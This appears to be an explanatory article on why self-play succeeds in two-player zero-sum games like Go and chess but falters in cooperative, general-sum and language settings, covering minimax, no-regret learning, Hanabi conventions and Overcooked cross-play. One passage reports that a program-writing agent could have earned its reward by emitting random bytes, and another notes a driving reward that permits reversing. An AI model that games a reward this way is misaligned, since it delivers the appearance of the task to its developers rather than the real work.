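# Limits of self-play in general-sum, cooperative and natural-language games

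## What self-play is and why it matters as a source of skill beyond human data

Self-play is a way of training an agent in which the other players are copies or earlier versions of it. The agent plays, a rule scores the result, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent based on the score, and the adjusted agent becomes its own next opponent or partner. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the idea from Samuel's checkers program through Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon to the Go programs of the last decade. In Go and chess, self-play has produced players that are stronger than any human and learned from no human games. Researchers have since tried the same method on driving, negotiation and the training of language models, where players often have to cooperate and there may be no fixed rule for deciding who won. It is less clear how much of the success in Go and chess carries over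 to these settings.

### One turn of the loop

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, is the standard example. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a cycle with four basic steps.

1. Play a game. One neural network controls both sides. For each position it outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure looks ahead from the position, running 1,600 simulations per move, and returns improved probabilities, from which the program samples its move.
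2. Score it. The rules of Go determine the winner, who receives +1; the loser receives −1.
3. Update the network, so that its move probabilities come closer to those the search returned and its estimate of winning comes closer to the actual result.
4. Repeat with the updated network on both sides.

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. After about three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

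The details of self-play vary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) replaced the search with a plain policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Its agent learned Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map, by always playing against the current network. Other systems draw opponents from a pool of past versions. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) ran the loop on a language model, GPT-3.5. Two copies negotiated over a collection of books, hats and balls for 500 games. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues that scored above average and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In all of these cases, a fixed rule outside the model supplied the score.

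### Games, policies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. A policy (or strategy) gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can observe. A best response is a policy that earns a player the highest payoff against a given set of policies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the rest. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write this condition in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* as $u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$, where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies.

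Their worked example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each choose whether to confess or lie, without knowing the other's choice. If one confesses and the other lies, the confessor serves one year and the liar eight. If both confess they serve seven years each, and if both lie they serve two. Confessing is always the best response, since it means seven years instead of eight if the other confesses, and one instead of two if the other lies. Both confessing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though each prisoner serves five more years than if both had lied. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing their choice alone, so it need not be a good outcome for the players.

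Games differ in how their players' payoffs are related. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as when two friends bet ten pounds on their tennis match. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not sum to a constant, so the players' interests can partly align. For example, a buyer and a seller haggling over a used car disagree about the price, but both lose if the sale falls through. In a cooperative game, every player gets the same payoff, as when two people carrying a sofa downstairs succeed or fail together.

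The number of players also matters. Only one person can win a five-player game of Monopoly, but two players may both profit from a trade that hurts the other three. This can't happen in chess, because there are only two players and whatever helps one hurts the other.

The same moves can make up different types of games. In the negotiation game of Liao and colleagues, each player's reward is $X + \lambda Y$, where $X$ is the value of the items that player takes and $Y$ is the value of the items the other player takes. The game is cooperative when $\lambda = 1$, general-sum when $\lambda = 0$ and zero-sum when $\lambda = -1$, with the same items and messages in each case. Generals.io likewise has one rule set for one-on-one, team and free-for-all play, though Straka and colleagues report learning results only for one-on-one play.

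### Imitation and its ceiling

The main alternative to self-play is imitation. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the moves in recorded human play. Suppose the recordings show ten pedestrians, each meeting somebody head-on on a narrow pavement, and nine of them step to their right while one steps left. A clone that steps right with probability $p$ gives these recordings a log-likelihood of $9 \ln p + \ln(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.9$. The trained clone therefore steps right nine times in ten and left one time in ten, as the pedestrians did, and its training objective does not take collisions into account.

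Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that an exact imitator never beats its best demonstrator. In their setting, several experts label the data, each chosen with equal probability. With unlimited data, the learner's policy becomes the average of the experts' policies. Expected reward is linear in the policy, so the learner's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward. In practice, imitators often do worse. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that imitators in chess, Go and Diplomacy underperform the players whose moves they learned from.

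A model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. Sampling at low temperature, which shifts probability toward the model's most likely move, in effect takes a majority vote among the players it learned from and filters out blunders peculiar to one player. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained chess models only on games by players below a chosen rating. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500, but the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap, which the researchers attributed to less diverse data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways an imitator can surpass its sources. It can learn each specialist's knowledge in that specialist's field, and it can combine pieces of knowledge that no single source combined. The paper's framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Imitation can therefore filter out people's errors and recombine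 their knowledge, but these results give little reason to expect it to discover skills that nobody has demonstrated.

The best evidence that self-play can produce skill beyond human data comes from a comparison in the AlphaGo Zero work. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught program rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play and came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training, which suggests that it did not learn the game the way humans do.

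AlphaZero extended the result to other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave one algorithm the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained a separate network for each without using human games. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to the chess engine Stockfish and eight to the shogi engine Elmo, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40.

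### An opponent that improves with the learner

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards. *Learning to Play* describes self-play as replacing that environment with the agent itself. A beginner faces a beginner, so its early games pose problems it can learn from quickly. As it improves, the problems get harder at the same pace, so nobody has to sort examples from easy to hard. A fixed set of human games has no such progression, and it provides no stronger opponent once the learner has matched it.

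An equal opponent is not always enough for learning to start. On the full-size Generals.io map, where a player wins by capturing the opponent's base, two random players hardly ever capture one, so they have almost nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues had to start training with the bases 2 to 6 cells apart and move them farther apart over five stages, until they were 17 to 28 cells apart. After that, wins and losses were the only training signal. Seven days of training on four graphics processors produced an agent that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

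Self-play appeals to people who build language models because human data is limited. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the growing scarcity of this data and questions whether a model under human supervision can surpass human level, since human feedback becomes less informative as the model catches up with its supervisors. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that can be gained from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

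A model that plays against itself can still be limited by its training examples. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses SPIN, a self-play method that trains a model to reproduce the behaviour in a dataset of example answers. The paper shows that one variant of SPIN directly minimizes a distance between the model's policy and the policy behind the examples, so the examples cap the skill the model can reach. AlphaGo Zero had no such cap because it was scored on winning at Go.

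### Measuring the distance from human play

Several methods combine self-play with human data by training the agent through self-play and penalizing it for deviating from a policy that imitates human behaviour. They usually measure the deviation with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$, where $\pi(a)$ and $\tau(a)$ are the probabilities that the two policies assign to action $a$. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities when actions are drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise.

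The pavement clone, which steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, gives these values:

| Agent's policy | KL from agent to clone | KL from clone to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right 0.9, left 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 0.5, left 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Always right | 0.11 | infinite |
| Always left | 2.30 | infinite |

For the second row, the first figure is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51$. The third row shows that the divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. The divergence from agent to clone is large when the agent favours actions that people rarely take, and small when the agent always takes the popular action. The divergence from clone to agent is large when the agent stops taking an action that people sometimes take.

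A KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a chosen coefficient. The fixed human-like policy it uses is called the anchor policy. Bakhtin and colleagues measure the divergence from agent to anchor in their work on Diplomacy, while Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measure it from anchor to agent when training simulated drivers in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

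### Two questions to ask of any self-play loop

Self-play has a well-defined target in two-player zero-sum games. Sound self-play algorithms converge to a policy that, in a balanced game, does not lose in expectation against any opponent. The target is less clear in a cooperative game, such as two people walking toward each other on a pavement. They pass safely if both step to their right or both step to their left. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria with the same payoff, and the rules give no reason to choose one over the other.

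The behavior that self-play converges on may be of no use with partners from outside the training loop. Two copies of an agent that have settled on stepping left always pass each other safely, but either would walk into nine of the ten pedestrians in the recordings. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that agents learning to communicate from scratch in a cooperative game would almost certainly not arrive at English. Similar failures have occurred without any dialogue, in the card game Hanabi and in "no-press" Diplomacy, a variant of the negotiation game in which players cannot send messages.

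Driving is a more practical example of the problem. Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded simulated cars for reaching a destination and penalized them for collisions and for leaving the road. This reward does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Cars trained without human data collided in 1.0 percent of tests among copies of themselves and in 2.7 percent among replayed human drivers. Part of that gap arises because replayed cars do not react and can hit the agent from behind. Counting only collisions that the agent caused, the rate among replayed human drivers was 2.1 percent. Adding a KL penalty to keep the agent's policy close to one trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving cut that rate to 0.7 percent. The same penalty raised the rate of leaving the road from 0.6 to 1.4 percent, so the share of fully successful trips barely changed.

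A self-play loop can also have a clear target that teaches nothing useful. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write small programs and another to predict their output. They first considered rewarding the program-writer for output that was hard to predict, but saw that it could earn this reward by injecting random bytes, from which the predictor can learn nothing. They instead adopted a reward that favours programs that extend what the predictor has recently learned. They say the self-generated data has value only insofar as the learning transfers to natural data, and the predictor did improve steadily with more computation on text, images and speech it had never trained on. The method still used some outside information, because the researchers chose the reward after trying several at small scale and tuned the training settings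 by checking the predictor against real text and DNA.

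## Why the guarantee holds for two opposed players and fails elsewhere

The guarantee behind self-play in Go and chess comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Take a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, and let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses policy $x$ and the second uses policy $y$. The second player receives $-u(x, y)$. The theorem states that

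$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y) = v.$$

On the left, the first player announces a policy and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the roles are reversed. Announcing a definite move is usually a disadvantage, since a player who announces "rock" loses to paper. The theorem shows that this disadvantage disappears once players may randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who announces "one third each" expects a payoff of 0 against any reply, which is the value $v$ of the game.

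A policy that secures $v$ against every reply is a minimax policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium is a pair of minimax policies. Self-play relies on two facts that follow from this. All equilibria have the same value, and their strategies are interchangeable, meaning that one player's half of one equilibrium and the other player's half of another also form an equilibrium. To see why, let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ be two equilibria. Then

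$$u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y') \ge u(x, y') \ge u(x, y).$$

The first and third steps hold because $x$ is a best response to $y$, and $x'$ to $y'$. The second and fourth hold because the second player minimizes $u$, and $y'$ is a best response to $x'$, and $y$ to $x$. The chain ends where it began, so all its terms are equal.

Self-play finds an equilibrium between an agent and a copy of itself, but after training the agent faces a different opponent. With two opposed players, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so the agent loses nothing if the new opponent learned a different equilibrium. If the opponent plays badly, the agent does at least as well as it did against its copy.

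Noam Brown measures a policy's distance from this ideal by its exploitability, which is how much the policy would lose to a best response. The slides of his thesis talk, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1 and choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

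### Why the average settles when the latest policy does not

The minimax theorem shows that a safe policy exists, but a training loop still has to find it. The most obvious loop, in which each new version of an agent is the best response to the version before it, can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the next plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, so the training record looks like steady progress, yet every version is as exploitable as possible. However, averaged over each cycle, the versions play each move one third of the time, which is the equilibrium.

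No-regret learning uses this averaging. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves than the player did. An algorithm is no-regret if the average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. One such algorithm is hedge, which Bakhtin and colleagues use for planning in Diplomacy. In each round it plays action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\kappa)$, where $Q(a)$ is the average payoff that $a$ would have earned so far and $\kappa$ is a temperature that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Hedge spreads its choices widely at first, then concentrates on the actions that would have done best against all the opponent's past moves, not just the latest one.

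When both players in a zero-sum game learn this way, their average policies approach equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the average policies and $\bar{u}$ the first player's average payoff.

1. No fixed policy would have earned the first player more than $\bar{u} + \varepsilon$ against the second player's history, so $\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) \le \bar{u} + \varepsilon$. This maximum is at least $v$, so $\bar{u} \ge v - \varepsilon$.
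2. The second player's payoffs are the negatives of the first player's, so the same argument gives $\min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \ge \bar{u} - \varepsilon$.
3. Together these give $\min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \ge v - 2\varepsilon$. The first player's average policy earns within $2\varepsilon$ of the game's value against any opponent at all.

The second step works only because one player's gain is the other's loss.

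Poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which tallies the regret for each action at every decision point. If a player bet and won $50 where another action would have won $100, the other action's regret rises by 50. CFR picks actions in proportion to their positive regret, but the average strategy can take a long time to settle. Brown gives the example of a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first round mixes them evenly and loses so much on average that the regrets of the first two actions both jump to about 333,333. CFR+, a widely used variant, then needs 471,407 rounds to settle on the action that pays 1. Giving later rounds more weight cuts this to 970.

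In large games, convergence may take more computation than is available. In The Transcript Desk's interview *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, Brown recalls that learning from scratch, like AlphaZero, did not work very well in the strategy game StarCraft. He thinks that a big enough network with enough training could in principle do without human data there, but that this is not practical.

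### Driving on the left, driving on the right

More computation may not help outside two-player zero-sum games. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in games with some cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with humans, even with infinite computing power and memory. Two small games show why.

In the driving game, two drivers approach each other, and each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin and earns 0.5 on average. The equilibria therefore differ in value, and their strategies are not interchangeable, because a driver who follows the "left" equilibrium earns 0 against one who follows the "right" equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use the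 same payoffs to show that a policy that is optimal in training can be worthless with a new partner.

Averaging fails here too. Suppose two copies both drove on the left in half of their training rounds and both drove on the right in the other half, earning 1 every time. The average policy of each is to choose left half the time. If the drivers follow these policies independently, they match only half the time and earn 0.5 on average, because averaging each policy separately loses the correlation between their choices.

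The demand game adds a conflict of interest. Two players divide 10 units by each writing down a demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Every exact split is an equilibrium. With a 6–4 split, for instance, the player with 4 would get nothing by asking for more and would get less by asking for less. The best demand therefore depends on what the partner demands. Demanding 6 is the best response to a partner who demands 4, but two players who have both learned to demand 6 get nothing.

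Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. It also arises in zero-sum games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and want to be as far as possible from one another. Three players could spread out evenly on a clock face at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, or in infinitely many other ways. If one player takes 12 from the first arrangement, another takes 5 from the second and the last takes 10 from an arrangement at 2, 6 and 10, two of them end up only two hours apart. Facebook AI noted in its account of the poker program Pluribus that a player can lose a game with more than two players while playing an exact Nash equilibrium strategy.

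Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. According to Brown and Sandholm, no known polynomial-time algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player non-zero-sum game, and zero-sum games with three or more players are at least as hard. Even with a faster algorithm, two players could still choose strategies from different equilibria, as when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right.

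### What no-regret learning still guarantees

In any finite game, when every player uses a no-regret algorithm, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of everyone's actions, such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept following $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[u_i(a)\right] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

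This condition means that no player has regret. The drivers' history, half left-left and half right-right, satisfies it because a driver who had always kept left would have earned 0.5 per round instead of 1.

A coarse correlated equilibrium generally needs something to coordinate the players, as a traffic light does at a junction. In self-play, the players' shared training history coordinates them. A trained agent paired with a stranger has no such shared history, so each player is left with only their own share of the distribution, which MacQueen and Wright call the marginal strategy.

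Marginal strategies from a single training run need not be in equilibrium with each other. MacQueen and Wright's example works like two friends choosing between two cafés. Meeting at the first café is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, meeting at the second is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and missing each other is worth −1 to each. If they alternate between the cafés together, each averages 0.5, and neither would gain by always going to the same one. If each instead follows their marginal strategy, tossing a separate coin to choose a café, they miss each other half the time and average −0.25. Ann could then raise her average to 0 by always going to the first café.

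Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because the players gain nothing from coordinating their moves. The proof above uses only the two averages and does not depend on which of the first player's moves coincided with which of the second player's.

### Why poker works anyway

Self-play has still worked in at least one popular game with more than two players. Pluribus, which Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Carnegie Mellon University reported two experiments. In one, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker, and came out ahead over 10,000 hands. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. According to Brown's slides, training the program cost less than $150.

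No theorem predicted this result. Bakhtin and colleagues describe six-player poker as highly adversarial, which suggests that its players have too little room to cooperate for conventions to matter much. MacQueen and Wright turn this intuition into a condition that can be checked. The game must be close to a set of separate two-player contests.

In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one strategy, uses it in a separate two-player game against each of the others, and receives the sum of the payoffs. A shop that sets one price and competes with several rivals is in roughly this position. If all players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, the marginal strategies of any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, so the players can follow them without a shared signal such as a traffic light.

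A Nash equilibrium strategy can expose a player to large losses if the other players change theirs. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can defend or relax, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other and their attacks cancel out. If player 1 alone attacked player 0 instead, player 1 would win $\beta$ from player 0 and lose $\beta$ to player 2, so player 1 has no reason to switch. But if players 1 and 2 both switch, player 0 loses $2\beta$.

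The condition that rules this out is subgame stability. It requires each pair of players to be close to equilibrium in their own two-player game, so that nobody's safety depends on what a third player is doing. MacQueen and Wright define a player's vulnerability as the most that the player's payoff can drop when new opponents replace the training partners. For a game with $n$ players they prove that

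$$\text{vulnerability} \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest gap between the game's payoffs and those of a constant-sum polymatrix game, and $\gamma$ is the most that any player could gain by deviating in one of the pairwise games. The proof works because opponents in a polymatrix game do not need to coordinate to do their worst. Each can do as much damage as possible in its own pairwise game, and near-equilibrium play limits that damage to $\gamma$ per opponent.

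A game can meet this condition in the situations competent players reach, even if it does not meet it everywhere. In another of their examples, Bad Card, a player who stays in with a bad card wins only if both opponents, who hold good cards, fold. No sum of pairwise payoffs can reproduce this, because one opponent's decision makes no difference when the other stays in, and in a sum it would then never make a difference. But folding a good card is a blunder, and once the researchers removed that option, the game split exactly into pairwise contests.

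Full Texas hold'em is too large to test, so MacQueen and Wright tested a three-player version of Leduc poker, a game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained 900 sets of strategies with CFR+ from different random starting points and divided them into 30 groups. Within the groups, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004, which puts the bound at about 0.026. The bounds were about 2.5 times the vulnerability they measured when they mixed strategies from separate training runs within a group. They conjecture that these small numbers also explain Pluribus's performance. The opponents in the test were all trained with the same algorithm, so the result does not cover players who collude or who learned the game in another way.

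The researchers also ran the test on a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. One player sees which of two hands has been dealt and sends one of two signals, and two others then each guess the hand. Everyone earns 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained 30 runs of CFR from different starting points. In some runs the players learned one meaning for the signals, and in others they learned the opposite. When players from different runs played together, the vulnerability was about 1, the whole payoff. The best polymatrix approximation they found paid everyone 0.5 whatever happened. That gives $\delta = 0.5$ and a bound of 1, which correctly allows for the loss of the whole payoff.

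### Safe against everyone, or good with the people who are there

Brown thinks the success of self-play in chess and Go has misled people about what it can do elsewhere. In an interview with Latent Space, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), he points out that Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where self-play converges to the minimax policy, which is also the policy the designers want. He raises this as an objection to the hope that language models will follow AlphaGo and its successors from human data through search to self-play, as they have already had counterparts of the first two steps. Notes on a lecture he gave at Berkeley in October 2025, *Lecture 06* (2025), record the same point as a claim that intuitions about self-play are "overfit" to games like these.

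He came to this view through Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation. He first tried to compute an unbeatable policy, as he had in poker, but found that this did not work in a game where players need one another's help. He compares the situation to sitting at a table where everyone is speaking French, so it makes sense to speak French too. DORA, a Diplomacy agent trained entirely by self-play, did well with copies of itself but badly with other players.

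The lecture notes suggest a different target, a "population best response", meaning the policy that earns the most against the people the agent will meet. Under this target, the best choice in the demand game depends on what those people demand. Suppose that of ten typical partners, one demands 4, six demand 5 and three demand 6. Demanding 4 always succeeds and earns 4, while demanding 5 succeeds seven times in ten and earns 3.5 on average, so 4 is better. If only one partner in ten demanded 6 and eight demanded 5, demanding 5 would earn an average of 4.5 and would be better. The minimax criterion does not distinguish between these demands, because each earns nothing against a partner who claims all 10 units.

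The main drawback of this approach is that it requires knowing the population, which may change once it notices the agent. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has been playing paper 60 percent of the time and the other moves 20 percent each. Always playing scissors would earn 0.4 per round, while the even mixture earns 0. But if the opponent is setting a trap and switches to rock, scissors loses 1 per round. Playing scissors is worthwhile only if the chance of a trap is below two in seven. Brown says in the Latent Space interview that the same is true in poker, where exploiting a weakness always opens up a weakness of one's own. He also recalls how much data this took, with the poker programs of the mid-2010s needing around 10,000 hands to profile an opponent, while a good human player needs about a dozen.

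There is a strong case for minimax play against unknown, hostile opponents. Libratus, Brown's earlier program for two-player poker, learned without any human data. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the best specialists in the game, who split $200,000 based on their results and so had good reason to look for weaknesses. Brown reports that it won with 99.98 percent statistical significance. A program built to exploit typical players would not have had the protection of minimax play against experts searching for its mistakes.

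In a zero-sum game, preparing for the worst is realistic, because an opponent who is trying to win is also trying to make the agent lose. It is unrealistic in the driving game, where other drivers could harm the agent only by wrecking their own cars. The policy with the best worst case is to toss a coin at every encounter, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5 against anyone, including a driver who is trying to crash. In Britain, a driver who keeps left gets 1, so the coin-tosser gives up half of the available payoff.

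However, players can still do badly with an unfamiliar partner when no player is trying to harm another. In the toy Hanabi game, all the players had the same goal, but they could still lose their entire score when paired with a partner from another training run.

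## How agents trained together form conventions that strangers cannot read

The meanings players learned for the two signals in toy Hanabi are conventions, shared ways of acting or signalling that work only because the partner follows them too. Agents also form conventions in the full card game, which researchers use to test how agents cope with partners they did not train with.

### The rules of Hanabi

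Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. Together they try to build five piles of cards, one per colour, each running in order from 1 to 5. Every player can see the other players' cards but not their own. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, describe the standard two-player version. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, which makes 50 cards in all. Each player holds five cards and does one of three things on their turn:

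- Play a card. If it is the next card its pile needs, it joins the pile. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which earns back a hint token.
- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The hint names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand.

Completing a pile with a 5 also earns back a token. The game ends when the team loses its third life, when all five piles are complete, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one more turn. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, so the maximum is 25.

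A pair can give at most 30 hints in a game with a perfect score. After the deal, 40 cards remain to be drawn, and each player gets one turn after the last draw, so the pair can play or discard at most 42 cards. A perfect score takes 25 plays, which leaves at most 17 discards. Each discard returns one hint token, and the pair also starts with eight and gains one for each 5 it plays. Naming the colour and number of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. A single hint can cover several cards, but a pair still gains a lot if its hints convey more than their literal meaning.

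### How a hint acquires a private meaning

A simplified game shows how two copies of an agent can arrive at a code. Suppose either the partner's leftmost or rightmost card is playable, with equal probability, and the hinter can say "red" or "blue". Let $p$ be the probability that the hinter follows the rule "red for leftmost, blue for rightmost", and let $q$ be the probability that the partner acts on the same rule. The team earns 1 if the partner plays the right card and 0 otherwise, so its average score is

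$$J(p, q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

1. Before training, both players act almost at random. By chance they lean slightly toward the same rule, say with $p = q = 0.52$.
2. The score rises with $p$ at a rate of $2q - 1 = 0.04$. Training therefore makes the hinter follow the rule a little more often.
3. The score rises with $q$ at a rate of $2p - 1$, which is now above 0.04. Training therefore makes the partner follow the rule more often too.
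4. Each change strengthens the incentive for the other, until $p = q = 1$ and the team scores every time.

If both players had started at 0.48, the same process would have driven $p$ and $q$ to 0. "Red" would then mean "rightmost", and this team would also score every time. But a hinter from the first run and a partner from the second would always fail, since $J(1, 0) = 0$. If each code is equally likely to emerge, two players from separate runs share a code half the time, so the average score with a stranger is 0.5, the same as guessing.

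In the full game, a colour hint could come to mean "play your leftmost card" in the same way. Suppose the partner's leftmost card is a white 1, which the team needs, and the partner also holds a red 4 and a red 5, which cannot be played yet. The agent hints "red", its copy plays the white 1, and the team scores. A person would probably think the hint was about the red cards, and playing either one would lose the team a life. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, mention a real case in which Hanabi agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to show that the newest card was playable.

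Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the objective of self-play as maximizing $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the expected score of two policies that train together. The objective does not include an outsider's policy, so it does not penalize a code that outsiders cannot read. The rules do not favour one code over another, since swapping the card colours throughout a game such as Hanabi leaves it unchanged.

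### Scores with a familiar partner and with a stranger

Agents play Hanabi extremely well with the partners they trained with. The best agent in Siu and colleagues' survey of two-player agents was SPARTA, which adds search to a learned policy and averages 24.6 points out of 25. The survey gives no score for SPARTA with unfamiliar partners.

Researchers measure how well agents play with unfamiliar partners through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed Hanabi as a benchmark, found that mixed teams of learned agents scored only slightly above zero. Hu and colleagues then tested a stronger method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They trained 12 models, using four network designs with three random starting points each, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The models averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with one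 another. In one badly matched pair, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

A good self-play score does not show whether agents can cooperate with partners they did not train with. Hu and colleagues also trained SAD agents with the extra task of predicting whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The self-play score barely changed, at 24.09, but the cross-play score rose to 17.65. They think the task encouraged agents to rely on what the hints had literally established.

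Cross-play scores can still overstate how well an agent will do with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with people, who lost all three lives in 85 percent of their games with it. The same people averaged 15.75 on the same decks with a bot trained by other-play, a method that shuffles the colours during training to discourage private codes, so their lack of skill does not explain the self-play bot's low score.

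### Conventions about who goes where

Conventions also form in games without hints. Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it to a serving counter to earn 20 points for the team. The researchers compared an agent trained by self-play, one trained in a small population of agents, and one trained with a behavioural clone of human players.

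Sixty people recruited online each played five kitchen layouts with one of the agents. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the other two layouts. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers excluded games in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

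In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there for soup while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually acted as if everyone would go round in one particular direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent had learned one convention, like a player in the driving game who has learned to drive on one side of the road.

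The clone-trained agent may instead have an advantage because a clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, which prepares the agent for more situations whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because the population-trained agent should also have been more robust but failed in similar ways. They accept that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score.

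Later researchers built on both ideas. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, credit the Overcooked study with establishing clones as stand-ins for people. They also cite Strouse and colleagues (2021), who tried to replace human data with populations of agents.

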